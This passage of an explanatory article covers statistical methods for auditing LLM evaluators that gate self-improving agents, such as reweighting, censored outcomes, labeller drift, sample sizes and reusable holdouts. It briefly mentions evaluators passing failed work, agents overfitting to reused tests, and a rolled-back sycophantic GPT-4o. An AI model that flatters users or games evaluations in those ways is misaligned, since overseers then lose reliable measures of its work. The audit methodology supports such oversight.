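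Labellers need all the relevant evidence, which extracts from a long output may leave out. To save money, Ren and Ahn at first gave their LLM evaluators only the beginning and end of long reports, typically about 6% of the text. Eighteen of 20 reports seemed free of internal contradictions when the evaluators read these extracts, but only one did when they read the full text. A person reading the same extracts would have missed the contradictions too.

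A labeller who knows that the evaluator passed a conversation may search less carefully for a failure. A customer's thanks could have the same effect, so the shop might ask labellers to record what the ledger shows before they read the chat.

### Reweighting an uneven sample

Suppose the agent handled 10,000 conversations last month. In 500 of them, the evaluator gave a pass but the payment log contained an error. The shop labels 100 of these and 200 of the other 9,500.

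| Group | Total | Labelled | Failed refunds found | Of these, rejected by the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, but payment error | 500 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| All others | 9,500 | 200 | 76 | 51 |

The shop deliberately chose many conversations from the worse group, so the unweighted failure rate of 156/300, or 52%, and specificity of 51/156, or 0.33, are misleading. Each labelled conversation should be weighted by the number of conversations it represents, which is its group's total divided by the number labelled in that group. The weights are 5 in the first group and 47.5 in the second.

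The estimated number of failures is then 80 × 5 + 76 × 47.5 = 4,010, or 40% of all conversations. The evaluator rejected about 51 × 47.5 = 2,423 of these failures, so its specificity is 0.60. Ren and Ahn use the same weights for their sample, which also contains extra difficult sessions.

The extra cases give the shop 80 examples of failures that the evaluator missed, which can reveal what it overlooks. They don't make the specificity estimate more precise here. Its 95% interval is about ±0.10, compared with ±0.09 from 300 random conversations, because about 90% of failures are in the larger group.

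### Conversations that end without a reaction

The audit should sample conversations where the customer went silent the same way as any others, because a labeller can still check the ledger. If the gate counts silence as a pass, the audit should too, since its purpose is to test the rule in use.

Some tasks leave no record to check. Suppose labellers can establish the outcome in 150 of 200 sampled conversations, and 100 of those were correct. Dropping the other 50 gives an accuracy of 67%, which is right only if they resemble the rest. Without that assumption, accuracy could be anywhere from 50% (if all 50 were wrong) to 75% (if all 50 were correct). Ren and Ahn argue that users who fail silently are the first to leave, so they mark such sessions as "censored", meaning the outcome is unobserved.

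Of 107 sessions they judged, 14 went smoothly, 34 involved a struggle, 13 were blocked and 46 were censored, so their outcome is unknown. Counting the censored sessions as smooth, instead of excluding them, would raise the smooth share from 23% to 56%.

Users' later behaviour can fill some gaps. After a session that ended in failure, the user's next session repeated the request 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.4% after a success. Return visits alone were misleading, because 79.1% of users came back within seven days after a failure and 60.4% after a success. When Ren and Ahn stopped counting repeated requests as returns, the figures fell to 47.5% and 55.7%, with overlapping intervals. They acknowledge that the new definition itself causes part of this reversal.

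### Labellers whose criteria shift

Labellers may not keep to the outcome even when it is written down first. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade the output of a model that extracted names from tweets and build automatic checks from their grades. The participants needed criteria to grade the output, but they also discovered their criteria by grading, which the researchers call criteria drift.

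Some participants added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two of them at first wanted every extracted item to be a proper noun, then decided most would be enough. Several wanted to change earlier grades, and one marked outputs as bad just to be consistent with previous grades. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because these depended on which outputs people saw. The study was small and covered one task, but teachers also revise their marking schemes as they read students' work.

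Labellers' standards could shift as a self-improving agent changes. A labeller who has read dozens of early refund confirmations may start to see them as normal. To limit this, the shop could run a practice round on 20 or 30 conversations that don't count, revise the instructions, and then keep them unchanged for the whole audit. If labellers later find a failure that the instructions don't cover, the shop should either record it separately or relabel everything under new instructions.

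Comparing audits also requires checking whether labelling standards have changed, by having labellers relabel some earlier conversations mixed in with the new ones. Suppose labellers pass 60% of March's conversations and 50% of April's. If they relabel 100 of March's conversations in April and the share that passes falls from 60% to 52%, most of the apparent decline comes from stricter labelling.

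### Tasks with more than one defensible verdict

The refund policy might require returned clothes to be "in good condition". If a jacket comes back with a loose button, one careful labeller could approve the refund and another could refuse it. Neither would be mistaken, so a majority vote would make the correct label seem more certain than it is.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of collecting labels when more than one verdict could be reasonable. Forced choice requires a labeller to pick one verdict, while a response set lets them mark every verdict that would be reasonable. Forced choice gives the same label to a firm "yes" and a "yes" from someone who would also have accepted "no". People and models may also pick differently from the same set of reasonable verdicts, so a judge can appear to disagree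 with people even when its response set would match theirs.

In tests with 11 rating tasks and eight language models, the judge chosen by forced-choice agreement sometimes performed up to 30% worse than the judge chosen using response sets. For rating the toxicity of online comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh under forced choice, but Mistral Small ranked first under response sets.

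That example depends on an assumption about what share of the people who hadn't called a comment toxic would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers had to model this share because the comments came with forced-choice labels only. In an earlier version of the analysis, Claude Sonnet 3.5 remained the better judge if the share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small overtook it at 30%.

The simplest remedy is to give labellers a third option and tell them to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. This can also reduce the amount of labelling needed. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, using one label per item with this option worked about as well for selecting judges as using three labels per item without it.

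If the shop's labellers mark 110 of 200 refunds correct, 70 wrong and 20 defensible either way, the shop can report the agent's accuracy as 55% to 65%. It shouldn't count the evaluator as wrong on those 20, whichever verdict it gave. The person who settles disagreements should first check whether the labellers disagree about the policy or one of them missed a ledger entry.

### How many failures an audit needs

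"No significant fall in specificity" is a poor pass criterion, because an audit with few failed cases will rarely detect a fall. Requiring a minimum specificity is safer. For example, the gate might stay in force only if the whole 95% interval for specificity lies above 0.45. With 170 failed refunds in the sample, an evaluator with a true specificity of 0.60 would pass about 98% of the time, and one with a true specificity of 0.45 only about 2.5% of the time.

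The shop will also want to know whether the evaluator has got worse since the last audit. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *s*₁ to *s*₂, the number of failed cases needed in each audit is roughly

n = 7.85 × [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)] / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)²

For a fall from 0.60 to 0.45, this is 7.85 × 0.4875/0.0225, or about 170 failed conversations. If 40% of refunds fail, the shop needs about 425 random conversations per audit. If only 5% fail, it needs 3,400, so it would have to sample more from the groups where failures are common.

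At six minutes per conversation, 425 conversations take about 43 hours to label once and 85 hours to label twice. The shop can reduce this time by having a program look up simple ledger entries and by giving only part of the sample to a second labeller. A business with only 200 conversations per audit, 80 of them failures, could reliably detect a fall from 0.60 only if it was to about 0.38 or lower, so it has little basis for letting a gate run unattended.

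### Repeated audits and the reusable holdout

Repeating the test every month raises the chance of a false alarm. If each audit has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 monthly audits is 46%, even if the evaluator never changes.

Reusing the same labels is worse. If the shop keeps every rewrite of the agent's instructions that does better on the same 200 test requests, the instructions will come to suit those requests better than new ones, just as a tuned evaluator looks best on the labels used to tune it. In *AgentEvolver*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn about this bias in their own self-improving system and treat comparisons made during development separately from held-out tests.

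Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse held-out data safely in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, keeps the held-out set hidden and answers questions such as "What share of requests does this rewrite get right?" It works roughly like this:

1. It calculates the answer on both the training data, which the team can see, and the held-out data.
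2. If the two answers are close, it returns the training answer, which the team already knew.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

It also adds noise to the comparison in the second step so that no single held-out case has much influence on the answers. A team therefore learns little that it could overfit to. A companion paper, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), develops the theory behind this approach.

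Suppose the shop has 1,000 training requests and 200 held-out ones, with a threshold of 5 points. If a rewrite gets 68% of the training requests and 66% of the held-out ones right, the shop would see a score of 68%. If it gets 75% and 62% right, the shop would see a score near 62% and know that the rewrite had overfitted. But with only 200 held-out requests, chance alone would produce a gap above 5 points nearly one time in five, and the budget would soon run out.

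*The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of its size. It proposes an alternative that returns only a pass or a fail. A small team could more simply use each labelled set for one decision, then move it to the tuning data and label a new set. A team using either algorithm would still need new labels eventually, because old requests don't represent new customers or an agent's new behaviour.

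### When to audit, and what to do on failure

Bodhwani and colleagues recommend starting an audit when there is a new judge or simulated user, when the candidate agents shift, or when choosing between nearly equal candidates, rather than on a fixed schedule. The last two could happen every night at the shop, so it would need a threshold. It might start an audit after a set number of accepted rewrites, after any change to the refund policy, or when satisfaction rises but verified refunds do not.

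Triggers can miss gradual changes, such as a slow shift in what customers ask for, so scheduled audits are still useful as a backstop. Ren and Ahn's design uses both. The shop could also label 15 random conversations a day, or about 425 in four weeks. This would reveal a sudden collapse within days, but the monthly estimate would average over many versions of the agent, so the shop should record which version handled each conversation.

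The right response depends on what has failed.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The evaluator misses more failures, but the agent is as accurate as before | Freeze the loop: keep serving customers with the current version but accept no more changes |
| The agent has become less accurate | Roll back to a version that passed an audit, and discard lessons learned since then |
| The evaluator fails on one kind of task | Narrow the gate's use to the other kinds |
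| Labellers disagree too often to tell | Freeze the loop, clarify the instructions and relabel |

Freezing the agent has little downside, so the shop can do it after one bad result and label a second sample before deciding whether to roll back. It should also test the older version on recent requests, because that version may have problems too. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, it restored a version that its chief executive had also called too sycophantic.

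### Expert review at a supercomputing centre

Two systems described in November 2026 put parts of this procedure into practice. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a support chatbot for users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. A diagnostic program reads the chatbot's logs and decides whether each answer failed and why, for example because the documentation lacked the information or the search didn't find it. Experts then review proposed improvements to the diagnostic program, the prompts or the documentation.

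To test the diagnostic program, three scientists labelled answers from 150 sessions and a fourth settled disagreements. An item that nobody answered stayed "uncertain" and never counted as agreement. The final reference set had 150 labelled answers, 98 for developing changes and 52 held out. All answers from the same session went into the same group.

For each change, the team named in advance the cases that should improve and the control cases that should stay the same. It also made a "null edit", which changed the wording but not the meaning. In two runs, null edits altered 9 and 11 of 171 diagnoses, so a small gain could easily be noise. The team accepted three of 12 real changes. Agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 answers, and from 35 to 40 of the 52 held-out ones.

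The held-out gain is encouraging but small. Even if five diagnoses improved and none got worse, the gain would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The team may also have used the held-out set to guide revisions, since they report reversing one after "evaluation agreement" fell from 72% to 66%.

The labels have two further weaknesses. About two thirds of the answers had only one expert label. The review screen also showed experts the program's diagnosis and evidence to accept or correct, so they may have agreed with it more often than they would have unprompted.

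The team also tested a repair to the chatbot, this time comparing it with a rerun of the unchanged system. With one model, the chatbot asked clarifying questions for 145 of 288 requests at first, 128 when rerun unchanged, and 101 with a new prompt. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole drop of 44 to the prompt, although the count fell by 17 without it. The new prompt also raised the number of times the chatbot failed to ask a necessary question, from 4 to 9. Jiang and colleagues leave that trade-off to experts. No documentation change has yet completed the whole process and reached the live chatbot, so the benefits for users are still unknown.

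The centre's own records were also unreliable, since 18% of support tickets marked complete had not been resolved. A team should check how staff fill in a business record before using it as the true outcome.

### A business-analysis agent with an automated audit

Ren and Ahn's system relies much less on people. A language model answers narrow questions about each conversation, such as whether the user repeated a request, and fixed rules turn the answers into verdicts. A second model answers the same questions for a sample of the conversations, and the system drops any question for which the kappa between the two models is below 0.60.

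The verdicts were more consistent when models answered narrow questions and rules decided the outcome (kappa 0.81) than when models judged directly how a session had gone (kappa 0.63). But both models were versions of Claude and could share mistakes, and nobody has yet compared the verdicts with human labels. Ren and Ahn say that agreement between models doesn't establish correctness, and they name a human-labelled set as the next step.

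Their test of the release gate would also be useful for human audits. In each of 4,000 trials, they randomly split users who had received the same service into two groups and checked whether the gate reported a difference. A test that treated every message as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users could shift the averages. After they grouped messages by user and adjusted the thresholds, the rate fell to 4.5%.

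Ren and Ahn then inserted artificial defects into one group's records. The gate had an 80% chance of catching a rise in the failure rate from 3.6% to 6.8%, so failures would have to nearly double before it could reliably detect the change. The shop could similarly add known failures to a labelling batch to find out how many its labellers miss. Ren and Ahn have proposed three fixes for their agent, but none was live when they wrote, so the gate has not yet been tested on a real release.

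### Does human approval waste feedback?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, object to the usual practice of training an agent, fixing its behaviour and retraining it when people notice a decline. A deployed agent changes its environment, meets situations that its training didn't cover, and faces changing conditions and goals. If it also receives a reward signal, they argue, the best agent never stops learning, and waiting for people to decide when and how to update it wastes the signal. They add that a fixed agent isn't necessarily safer. If the shop extended its return window from 30 to 60 days, a fixed agent would start refusing valid refunds.

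One of their examples is Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers, which learns continuously from the results. It enabled millions of extra rides a year and raised annual revenue by more than $30 million. Another is Cursor's code-completion tool, which updates about every two hours. It showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

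A completed ride is a more trustworthy signal than an accepted code suggestion. The ride is close to the outcome Lyft wants, but the suggestion may contain a bug. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to signals that "can be trusted", yet they list click-through and acceptance rates as reliable without checking them against correctness. A human-labelled audit can show whether a signal meets their condition.

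Their argument is stronger against requiring a person to approve every update. Suppose the shop's loop gains 0.2 points of accuracy a night when the evaluator is sound and loses 0.5 when it isn't. Letting the loop run improves accuracy on average if the chance that the evaluator is unsound is below 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. A recent successful audit could justify letting it run unattended for a while. Behdin and colleagues themselves recommend continuous validation and a fallback version, and Lyft tested its system extensively before using it everywhere.

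### Delay and privacy

Even a well-run audit only covers the agent's past behaviour. If the shop waits ten days for missing payments to show up, the nightly loop may have made ten more changes by the time labelling starts. The shop could slow the loop to match that delay, or run each rewrite in a test environment where labellers can inspect the ledger immediately. The test environment is faster but can't reproduce everything that real customers do.

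Labellers also have to read private conversations and payment records. Removing names and card numbers helps protect customers' privacy, but removing too much can hide the evidence labellers need. The shop could have a program check whether the payment arrived and show labellers only the result. It could also keep the labelling in-house, as Argonne does by restricting its review tools to signed-in staff. If customers can opt out of having their conversations read, the sample may not be representative, so the shop should report how many opted out.
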